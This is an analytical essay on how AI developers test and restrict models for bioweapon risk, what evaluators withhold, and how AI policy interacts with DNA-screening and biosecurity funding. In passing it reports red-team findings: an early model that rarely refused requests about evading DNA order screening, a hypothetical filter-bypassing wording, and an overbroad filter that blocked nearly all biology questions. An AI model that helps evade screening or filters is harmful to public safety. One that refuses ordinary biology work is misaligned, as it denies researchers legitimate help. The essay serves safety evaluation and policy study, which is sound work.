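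Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was "largely justified", because the tests covered a good part of the threat pathway and could not rule out that the model was dangerous. They saw the tests as a reason for caution but not as proof of danger, which is close to Anthropic's own position. The company had written that it was unsure how its test results translated into the real world and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

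OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer on a user's behalf. It applied the protections for its "High" level of biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

### Danger shown and danger not excluded

Neither company waited for tests to show that its models were dangerous. The Active Site trial illustrates how much the choice of rule matters, because two developers could read its results correctly and still make different decisions. The confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the control group's success rate. A developer that acts only on proven uplift would do nothing, because the interval includes 1, while one that acts unless it can exclude a doubling would add protections, because the interval extends beyond 2.

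The Amazon researchers' framework counts uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter, and evaluators must choose the criteria before the trial. This gives a developer a clear answer and prevents it from changing the criteria after seeing the results. The study's findings informed Amazon's decisions about deployment. The drawback of the framework is that small trials rarely produce significant results, so a company that wanted to avoid the expense of protections could run a small one.

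Anthropic's rule gives a company the opposite incentive, because weak tests leave more doubt and so lead to more protection. But it only works for companies that test their models and take the results seriously. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk.

In principle, a developer can compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the yearly harm it would cause if so, *e* the share of that harm the protections would prevent, and *C* their yearly cost to legitimate users and the company. Protections are worth having if

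*q* × *e* × *H* > *C*

With Righetti's figure of $100 billion for *H*, protections that cost $1 billion and prevent 80% of the harm would be worthwhile if there were more than a 1.25% chance that the model is dangerous, which is far below the level at which anyone would call the danger proven. If the true harm were only $1 billion, the same protections would not be worthwhile even for a model that is certainly dangerous. Because estimates of harm differ so widely, people who agree about a model's abilities can still reasonably disagree about whether to restrict it.

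Waiting for proof is most costly for downloadable models, which a developer cannot recall, and the slow pace of laboratory trials lengthens the wait.

The drawbacks of caution grow over time. As models reach top scores on the tests that once offered reassurance, developers can rule out danger for almost none of the leading models, and the same precautionary rule applies to all of them. Protections are also hard to remove, because a developer would need strong evidence of safety. Much of the burden falls on biologists, as it did when Anthropic's filter for Claude Fable 5 blocked nearly all questions about biology.

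A company can also delay a model instead of restricting it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical abilities in hacking. The Opus 4 decision followed the same reasoning in a different field. But a filter for biology affects a minority of users, whereas a delay affects all of them and may let a less cautious competitor get ahead.

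### Where the thresholds stood in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds the company now uses for chemical and biological weapons. They roughly match the floor and the ceiling. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity Anthropic considers the main limit on developing new weapons. The higher threshold therefore directly applies the idea that the hardest step controls the risk.

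In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one either. These results are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revised the threshold for novel weapons.

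Anthropic held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In May 2025, it had added protections because it was uncertain whether Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold. This time it released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. That is defensible if the chance that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the relevant threshold was much smaller than it had been for Opus 4, or if the existing safeguards would also hinder an expert. But the filters were designed mainly for novices and known weapons. MCNAIR agreed with the judgement but thought it depended too heavily on the subjective opinions of a few people.

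A decision to protect a model reduces the risk only if the protections are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biology filters had been off for exchanges with its contractors from May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, until April 2026. Anthropic downgraded the verdict on its own risk that it had published in February. Contractors are fewer than the public and easier to identify, so the gap was probably less dangerous than the same failure in the public product. It still matters for the forecasts, because the Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts to assume that safeguards were in place when they predicted that safeguards would remove most of the added risk.

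## What is withheld, and what secrecy costs

A developer that bases a release decision on test results must also decide how much of them to publish. Publishing details lets outsiders check the developer's reasoning, but it may also show attackers where a model helps most. Biologists faced a similar choice over the mousepox and H5N1 papers, and AI evaluators have borrowed many of their rules from what biologists learned.

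### Three recommendations from biology

In 2018, Lewis and colleagues looked back on those disputes and made three recommendations. Before starting work, scientists should try to predict whether it will produce hazardous information. They should consider how much that information would help people with good intentions as well as those with bad ones. And they should disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages plausible bad actors relative to good ones.

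Whether publishing information helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on who the attackers are. If only a few sophisticated groups are likely to attack, information that is easy to discover can circulate widely, because those groups probably have it already and defenders can use it. If many unsophisticated people might attack, publishing the same information is riskier, since many of them would never have found it. Evaluators who worry mainly about novices therefore have a reason to withhold even information that an expert would find obvious.

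The third recommendation sometimes favours openness. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. But withholding the sequence also meant that fewer groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually studied the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. With more openness, someone might have corrected the mistake sooner.

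*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) turns ideas like these into a procedure for RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. Researchers complete a short form before they submit a proposal. If the project goes ahead, they answer 16 more questions within eight weeks of its start, and no later than its midpoint. They repeat both forms at the end, in case the work has produced an unforeseen hazard.

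The researchers also score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. Managers use these scores and written answers about risks and benefits to decide whether to publish everything, leave out hazardous parts such as the methods, share the results only with people who need them, or stop the research. For a project that scored 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, the recommendation would be to publish without the methods or sensitive data.

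A five-point scale is crude for rare disasters. It puts chances of 0.01% and 1% in the same lowest band, although for a misuse that would kill 100,000 people the first means 10 expected deaths and the second means 1,000. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a direct calculation for unlikely but very severe harms. In difficult cases managers can convene a panel that includes outside experts, but the centre still makes the final decision.

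### Attention hazards

Information can be hazardous even if it contains no instructions. An attention hazard is the risk of alerting people to a danger they had not considered or taken seriously. Lewis and colleagues give an example from before the Second World War. Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, which led Japan to conclude that those powers considered the weapons useful and inspired its own programme.

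Removing technical details does not solve this problem, because the headline itself attracts attention. Repeating the general idea that a chatbot might help with a biological attack probably adds little risk, because years of news coverage have made it widely known. But saying that a particular named model is unusually helpful with one kind of attack could still add a great deal of risk.

### What AI evaluators hold back

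The simplest precaution is to publish a conclusion without the findings behind it. Anthropic did this in its 2023 account of expert red-teaming, and OpenAI did the same after two pandemic experts tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers learn how worried the experts were but can't judge whether the worry was justified.

Evaluators also keep question sets private. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan, or how much technical detail its answers needed.

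Harmless stand-in tasks let researchers publish more. They may also be the only lawful option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that an uplift study of real weapons work could violate national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Turner quotes OpenAI's system card on one stand-in exercise, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Someone still has to explain how closely such a task resembles the dangerous one, and that explanation may be too sensitive to publish.

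Another approach is to give a few vetted outsiders secure access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one case. SecureBio received several versions of the model on 26 October, including one without biological safeguards. It found that an early version, tested with its separate filters turned off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders, though versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release, and published a summary in December.

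Developers can also brief governments privately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's policy, under which the company aims to share relevant information with authorities if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. The company decides what is relevant and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports when it releases a model.

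Government testing bodies also have to decide what to share with one another. If the UK and US institutes shared their detailed methods, more countries could test models. But *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that a leak could help malicious actors draw out the abilities the tests were designed to detect. Sharing results without a developer's agreement could also damage the relationship that gives an institute access to models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats some testing for dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but says methods for drawing out more of those abilities may be too sensitive to share.

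### The industry's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information about these evaluations into three levels. It reflects the member companies' preliminary thinking after discussions with experts. An asterisk marks information that may move to another level depending on what the test finds.

| Tier | Who receives it | What it includes |
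|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field of biology, general method, participants' background, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, general account of how testers enhanced the model\* |
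| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and, when appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data, private datasets |

In the first tier, evaluators who use a benchmark should publish one example question, with details such as the name of a virus removed if necessary. They should also report how well the human participants did. The Forum thinks neither practice needs to add much risk.

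The second tier exists because specialists need more detail than the Forum considers safe to publish. A full threat model might identify the step in an attack where help matters most. There was no consensus on how much to disclose publicly about enhancements, the extra tools or training that testers give a model to get its best performance. Many experts wanted developers to publish them, since a poor score means little if the testers made no serious effort to improve it.

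The third tier is mostly for weaknesses that somebody could exploit immediately. Evaluators can share them more widely after the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. SecureBio handled the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra in roughly this way. This would be harder with a model such as Beam, whose weights anyone can download, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

### One finding at three levels

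Suppose a developer recruits 40 science graduates and gives half of them an unreleased model. All 40 attempt a harmless stand-in for one step of an attack. Fourteen of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with 6 of the 20 without it. The testers also find a way to word requests that gets past the model's filter.

At first the public might learn nothing, because the Forum advises against publishing findings that point to an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. The developer could then report that in a controlled biology trial, 70% of science graduates succeeded with the model and 30% without it. Readers could calculate that the true difference probably lies between about 12 and 68 percentage points. They could not repeat the trial, or tell which step the task represented, how closely the task resembled that step, or whether an attacker could avoid it.

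Researchers in a trusted network would learn which step the trial tested, the details of the task, and the reasoning that connected the step to an attack. They might object that the result matters much less if an attacker could buy what the participants had to make. They could also run the same trial on another model. They would not need the wording that defeated the filter, although the developer could tell them that a weakness existed.

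The developer would know everything, and a government agency might too, but only if the developer decided to tell it. Officials could then use the information to tighten controls on the materials the step requires, or to check whether rival models had the same weakness.

Some experts the Forum consulted want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The details are probably less hazardous in such cases, and outsiders have more reason to check them because a false claim of safety could lead to a dangerous release. This rule is sensible for a single test, but it could distort the public record. If developers describe reassuring results fully and alarming ones vaguely, the case for safety will be better documented in public than the case for danger.

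### What outsiders cannot check

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) describes machine-learning researchers as used to more openness than this. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) asks readers to treat safety evaluations like any other experiment and consider what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Readers can't determine either if they see only the conclusion.

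Small choices of method can change a test's apparent result. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which each question had a single correct option. An earlier model, o1, had also scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, with several correct options, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later, so OpenAI's failure to show the improvement isn't evidence of concealment. But finding the difference took a second group with access to the questions.

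Secrecy about hazards doesn't explain every omission either. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the human experts' scores, which were available elsewhere. Adding them showed that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of the test. None of the three developers' reports in that review included an example question, though both the Forum and independent researchers think example questions can be published safely.

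A developer with weak evidence can therefore give the same explanation as one with dangerous evidence, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it has. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They do not accuse AI developers of anything similar, but such cases make it hard to argue that a good reputation can replace evidence.

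The problem is most serious for policymakers, who may have to write rules based on conclusions they can't examine. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this argument about the risk of losing control of AI. She writes that companies seldom make structured claims that somebody could clearly verify or refute, and that much of the talk about auditing them is therefore premature. The situation is somewhat better in biology, because developers have at least defined thresholds and run tests against them.

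### Why evaluators do not simply publish

Wasil and colleagues stress that a developer can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. This favours withholding when nobody is sure how hazardous something is. Lewis and colleagues also think uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, but add that information about the size of a hazard is very valuable. A good evaluation provides that information, so the irreversibility of publishing cannot justify keeping everything secret indefinitely.

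Publication can also spoil a test. If its questions end up in the data used to train later models, those models may memorise the answers. A model that could answer 40% of the questions by reasoning, but has memorised 30% of the test, would score about 58% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4). An inflated score usually benefits the developer, but on a test for dangerous abilities it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If the memorised answers are themselves hazardous, the model has also learned something harmful.

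Researchers withhold harmless tests for the same reason. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduces a benchmark called VirBench. Its code is public, but the full set of questions is available only on request. OpenAI has collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to test whether a model can predict how experiments will turn out. That test will become less reliable as the academics publish their work.

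The security argument is weaker when similar information is already public. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, searched 52,713 biology papers posted online before peer review and found 2,361 that contained keywords from official lists of sensitive research. A language model read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches and flagged 232 as possible dual-use concerns. If the other matches were similar, about 1% of all 52,713 papers would be flagged. The estimate is rough, because experts did not check the model's judgements on a large scale and its scores varied between runs, but it suggests that biologists have no settled practice of secrecy. Still, a list of the questions that specialists consider decisive could save an attacker a lot of searching, even if every answer were public.

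### An open trial and a public alarm

The Active Site trial with beginners shows how much researchers can publish about a sensitive subject. Hong and colleagues published their plans, success criteria and analysis code. Readers can see that the researchers changed their main statistical test because few participants had succeeded, and did so before learning who had been in which group. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication and approved it.

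The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board, although its own disclosure tiers would normally keep the detailed methods of an uplift study private or within trusted networks. Hong and colleagues could be more open partly because their tasks were harmless stand-ins. Access to the participants' transcripts later let Rodriguez and colleagues revise the explanation for one of the main results.

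Kevin Esvelt, by contrast, wanted his demonstrations to attract attention so that officials, and later newspaper readers, would take a danger seriously. Lewis and colleagues accept that raising the alarm can justify disclosure, but think the case has to be stronger when the possible harm is catastrophic. Esvelt's decision to hold back his most dangerous chatbot conversations was responsible, but it meant that newspaper readers could judge his warning only by the milder ones.

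A public demonstration can therefore create an attention hazard while giving outsiders little evidence to check. It may still be worthwhile if the people who could reduce the danger don't know about it. This justification was stronger in 2023, when few officials had thought about the subject, than it is now that the leading developers routinely test for the danger.

### Checking without publishing

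Several proposals would let outsiders check a developer's claims without making hazardous details public. Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, a developer can omit sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can meet it if readers can see the flaws in the test.

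*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that a committee withholding information should record who might misuse it, how much harm they could do and whether redaction would be enough. A public log would show the type of material withheld, which committee members signed the decision and the date on which they would reconsider it. Others could then challenge a restriction as too broad, or object if it continued past that date.

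These arrangements depend on how much the evaluators can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure about a model's training data, set-up, internal tests and safeguards. More disclosure allows a more accurate evaluation but increases the risk of a leak and the developer's workload. An evaluator that relies on a company for access may also hesitate to criticise it publicly.

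Outsiders can do some checks without permission once a model is on sale. A system card describes safeguards only at launch, so SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports how models' responses to the BioTIER requests change over time. In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless requests to answering about 57%. But these tests cover only the released product, with its safeguards on.

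Setting a date to review each restriction would be useful because hazards change. A weakness in a filter may matter little once the developer has fixed it and withdrawn the old version. Information about a difficult laboratory step can become more dangerous as equipment gets cheaper, so some results that are safe to publish today may not be in five years.

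## Do the two communities compete for policy attention?

Testing and restricting AI models is only one way to make a biological attack less likely or less deadly. Governments can also watch for unusual outbreaks, stockpile drugs and protective equipment, and require companies that make DNA to check their customers' orders. Specialists were working on all of these before language models existed. Fear of AI could now be drawing money and official attention away from that work, or it could be persuading politicians to support it at last.

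### What each hypothesis predicts

If the two fields compete, then money, staff or legislative effort would move from established biosecurity measures to tests of language models. For example, a disease surveillance programme might lose roughly what a model-testing programme gained. If the fields reinforce each other, the established measures would gain money, votes or urgency, and the people responsible for those gains would give AI as a reason.

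A shrinking share of total funding does not prove competition. Suppose a government spends $95 million a year on established biosecurity and $5 million on testing AI models, and later spends $100 million and $30 million. The established work's share has fallen from 95% to 77%, but its budget has grown. The two fields competed only if the established work would have received more than $100 million without AI, which nobody can observe. Both budgets can also change for reasons unrelated to either field, such as a new president who wants a smaller government.

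### What governments asked of AI developers

Biology featured in AI policy from early on. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, as PBS News reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*. They promised internal and external red-teaming for national security concerns "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". According to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), an accompanying fact sheet listed biosecurity among the most significant sources of AI risk.

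President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) that October. The order defined the models it covered partly by whether they could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use biological and similar weapons (quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2023). Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Specialised biological models are much smaller than leading language models, so the higher threshold would have missed them.

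President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By December, Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was asking Congress to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) define which biological models need oversight. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, welcomed CAISI's work with developers on language models but said that biological models and automated laboratories had not received the same treatment. She also pointed out that no federal law required developers to give CAISI their test results.

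State and European rules also concentrate on models. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act addresses similar harms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four categories that developers of the most advanced models should assess. None of these rules requires anyone to screen DNA orders. The federal approach is still voluntary. In October 2026 Trump and the leaders of some of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight of risks that include biosecurity.

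Biological risk helped to shape AI policy, but the resulting rules and testing are weak evidence that the two communities compete. Developers pay for much of the testing, and the rules took no money from the budgets for surveillance or preparedness. They did take up some of the time that legislators and officials could have spent on other biosecurity measures.

### DNA orders

The best evidence that the two communities reinforce each other comes from the screening of DNA orders. Suppliers that screen check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, but screening was voluntary.

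The 2023 order on AI changed this by turning a long-standing voluntary practice into a funding requirement. It told the White House to write a screening framework, which *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* describes as a way to reduce the risk that people misuse advanced AI. The framework came out on 29 April 2024, six months after the order. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, explains that the framework required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that follow it.

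The requirement was soon disrupted when Trump signed a new order in May 2025, on the safety of biological research, that told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. AI models improved greatly over those months, but concern about AI evidently did not make the government work faster.

The new policy is stricter than the old one, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who their customers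 are, and report suspicious orders. NIST will red-team the suppliers rather than rely on their assurances. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy exempts privately funded laboratories and companies. A later president could change it, and NIST's part depends on available funding. Only Congress can close these gaps. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar that would require every company selling synthetic DNA to US customers to screen its orders. In mid-November 2026, NTI was still urging Congress to reconcile the House and Senate screening bills and pass them.

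AI companies have lobbied for such a law. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), an open letter that asked Congress to make screening mandatory. Kevin Esvelt and David Relman, whose own tests of chatbots had alarmed them, also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and executives of companies that make DNA. The letter cites progress in AI as a reason for urgency, but calls the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and adds that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

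That last point makes it hard to say how much AI contributed. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated DNA screening as an important safeguard, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* praises the plan for recognising the need to invest in biosecurity. Yet the order that required the new policy was about dangerous pathogen research, which has been disputed since the H5N1 papers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, support from industry and biosecurity incidents. Worry about AI may be part of the national security concern, but industry support and biosecurity incidents could have produced pressure for screening without it. Hopkins also points to parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand,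 and thinks that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market.

The 2024 framework is much clearer evidence of reinforcement than the 2026 policy that replaced it, because an AI order directly required the framework. The 2026 policy had several causes, and nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

### Staff and budgets

The established biosecurity community lost White House staff after Trump returned to office. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had a biological security team of as many as 30, according to a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Afterwards, there were times when nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The White House pandemic office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and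 none from mid-2025. But when NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported on the office in 2026, it had one health official, and a second biosecurity specialist worked at the National Security Council.

AI is an unlikely cause of these losses. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026), by a former council staff member, describes a mass removal of career officials on the third day of Trump's second term, followed by waves of firings in April and May. Those cuts went far beyond biology. The same administration had also just revoked the main federal order on AI safety, so both fields were set back at the same time.

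It is less certain how much the government's ability to respond declined. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* calls the reductions a cause for concern but cautions against treating every reorganisation as a loss of preparedness, since the administration moved pandemic work into the National Security Council. That caution is fair about the number of offices but less persuasive about the number of staff, because one or two specialists can hardly follow everything that 15 or 30 did.

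By August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its biological defences again. The Washington Post linked this to officials' growing fear that AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create. OpenAI had briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. This is the kind of change we would expect if attention to AI risk reinforces attention to biosecurity, but AI was not the only influence. The administration had reopened the pandemic office that spring after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

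Competition between the two communities is also a poor explanation for proposed federal budget cuts. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* lists several. BARDA, which funds the development of drugs and vaccines against biological threats, would lose $361 million, or about 36%. Project BioShield, which buys the finished products, would lose $100 million, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would lose about $5.4 billion, half its budget. An article quoted there attributes the cuts to the administration's wish to reduce federal spending in general.

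Tests of AI models cost far too little to account for such sums. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so the proposed cut to BARDA alone equals the cost of 190 such trials.

The proposed cuts suggest that fear of AI helps some parts of biosecurity more than others. It has done the most for DNA screening, which hinders deliberate attackers. It has not protected surveillance and preparedness from proposed cuts, although both would also help against natural epidemics. While the pandemic office was empty or nearly empty, the United States had a record measles outbreak and a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. Testing language models would not have helped with either. Officials who come to biology through AI may see less reason to fund surveillance and preparedness.

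### What specialists ask for

Biosecurity specialists' main proposals from late 2025 and 2026 cover much more than language models, which suggests that AI has not taken over their attention.

| Proposal | Language models and agents | Biological models and data | Biology whatever the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pannu, December 2025 | Fund CAISI to track the benefits and risks of language models, agents and laboratory robots | Define which biological models need oversight; control access to the riskiest data; update laboratory safety rules for AI-designed organisms | Require DNA suppliers to screen orders |
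| RAND, August 2026 | Limit access to dangerous information | Protect the tools and datasets most open to misuse | Restrict access to materials; detect signs of misuse; prepare for outbreaks |
| Panjabi, October 2026 | Have independent experts red-team models before release | Mark and trace designs made with biological AI tools | Expand screening at DNA suppliers and remote laboratories |

Only one of Pannu's five requests is mainly about language models, and she told Congress that the risks of biological models were relatively neglected. She also wanted the government to pay for defensive uses of AI, such as earlier outbreak detection and better materials for reusable respirators, because companies have little commercial reason to develop them.

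*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes the nine measures in RAND's report. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Owens that AI had luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. The report treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attacker has less to gain if health services can contain the outbreak. Guerra acknowledges that biology is an open science and that restrictions could slow it down, so she proposes tiered access that would let legitimate scientists use the sensitive datasets. In September, she argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) that these layers of defence should be built before AI's ability to help with bioweapons becomes undeniable.

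Raj Panjabi (2026) is more concerned with when governments should act. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, he recalls a night in 2023 when H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. The national security adviser in effect asked whether to wake the president, and Panjabi said no. His team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the signal for an emergency, and the surveillance data showed no unusual number of cases.

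He wants similar triggers for AI, each with an action attached. They include evidence that someone without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required expert judgement, and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. The results of laboratory trials would then directly affect biosecurity policy. Someone would still have to decide how large a reduction is "substantial", and Active Site's inconclusive trial shows that proof might take a long time.

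The older biodefence institutions have added AI to their work without dropping the rest. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) makes AI the sixteenth technology priority in its programme. The commission asks for benchmarks, red-teaming and repeatable uplift trials with meaningful baselines, but it also wants investment in surveillance, diagnostics and medicines. Listing AI as a priority does not itself take money from the others, so competition would appear only when someone had to divide a fixed budget among all sixteen.

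Some specialists see an imbalance. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, observe that researchers have done significant work to evaluate AI models and biological design tools, while practical steps to reduce the risk remain underdeveloped. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for at least as much attention to AI's possible contribution to biosecurity as to the threat it poses. Testing may be crowding out prevention. Prevention may also take longer, since a developer can commission a test within weeks, whereas a national screening system needs legislation, technical standards and industry cooperation.

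### Who gains from talk of bioweapons

AI companies may have reasons to emphasise biological danger, because a model that might help to build a weapon sounds powerful, which attracts investors. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks whether warnings of AI catastrophe are a ploy to raise a company's value before it sells shares, or a distraction from complaints about its wealth and use of natural resources. She doesn't know, but suspects the truth is somewhere in the middle. She thinks AI mainly lowers barriers to knowledge, and that the physical work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

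The companies could benefit in other ways. Large developers can afford costly testing requirements more easily than small developers can. OpenAI has warned officials about biological risks and worked with the administration to provide a model designed for biodefence, so it could gain from both the warnings and the model.

Caution has also hurt developers commercially. Anthropic's original biology filter on Claude Fable 5 made the model much less useful to a group of potential customers. Supporting mandatory DNA screening, by contrast, costs an AI company almost nothing, so the chief executives' signatures on the June letter are weak evidence of their sincerity. The signatures of DNA manufacturers are stronger evidence because those companies would have to do the screening. But they also have a commercial interest in a law, since many already screen voluntarily and it would stop less careful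 competitors from undercutting them.

The companies' motives don't determine whether the danger is real. Active Site and RAND, which do not develop the models, found no significant effect on the main measures in their trials. If the companies' warnings were only marketing, independent trials should keep finding no significant effect as models get stronger. Specialists outside the companies are also worried. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey is evidence of sincere concern, though many of those experts may have formed their views from the companies' own reports.

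Many AI safety campaigners worry most about losing control of AI systems, a danger that is unfamiliar and hard to demonstrate. Officials can easily picture a pandemic, so biology may be the most persuasive example for people who want broader rules on AI. The 2023 order is consistent with this, because it used the danger of biological and other weapons to help define which general-purpose models developers had to report.

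However, at least one AI policy group has worked on a measure that does nothing about other AI risks, which it would have little reason to do if biology were only a convenient example. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to write DNA screening into law so that the rules would not change with each administration. The same campaigners may care about biosecurity and also find biology a useful example, and a biosecurity specialist who wants the law may not care which motive is stronger.

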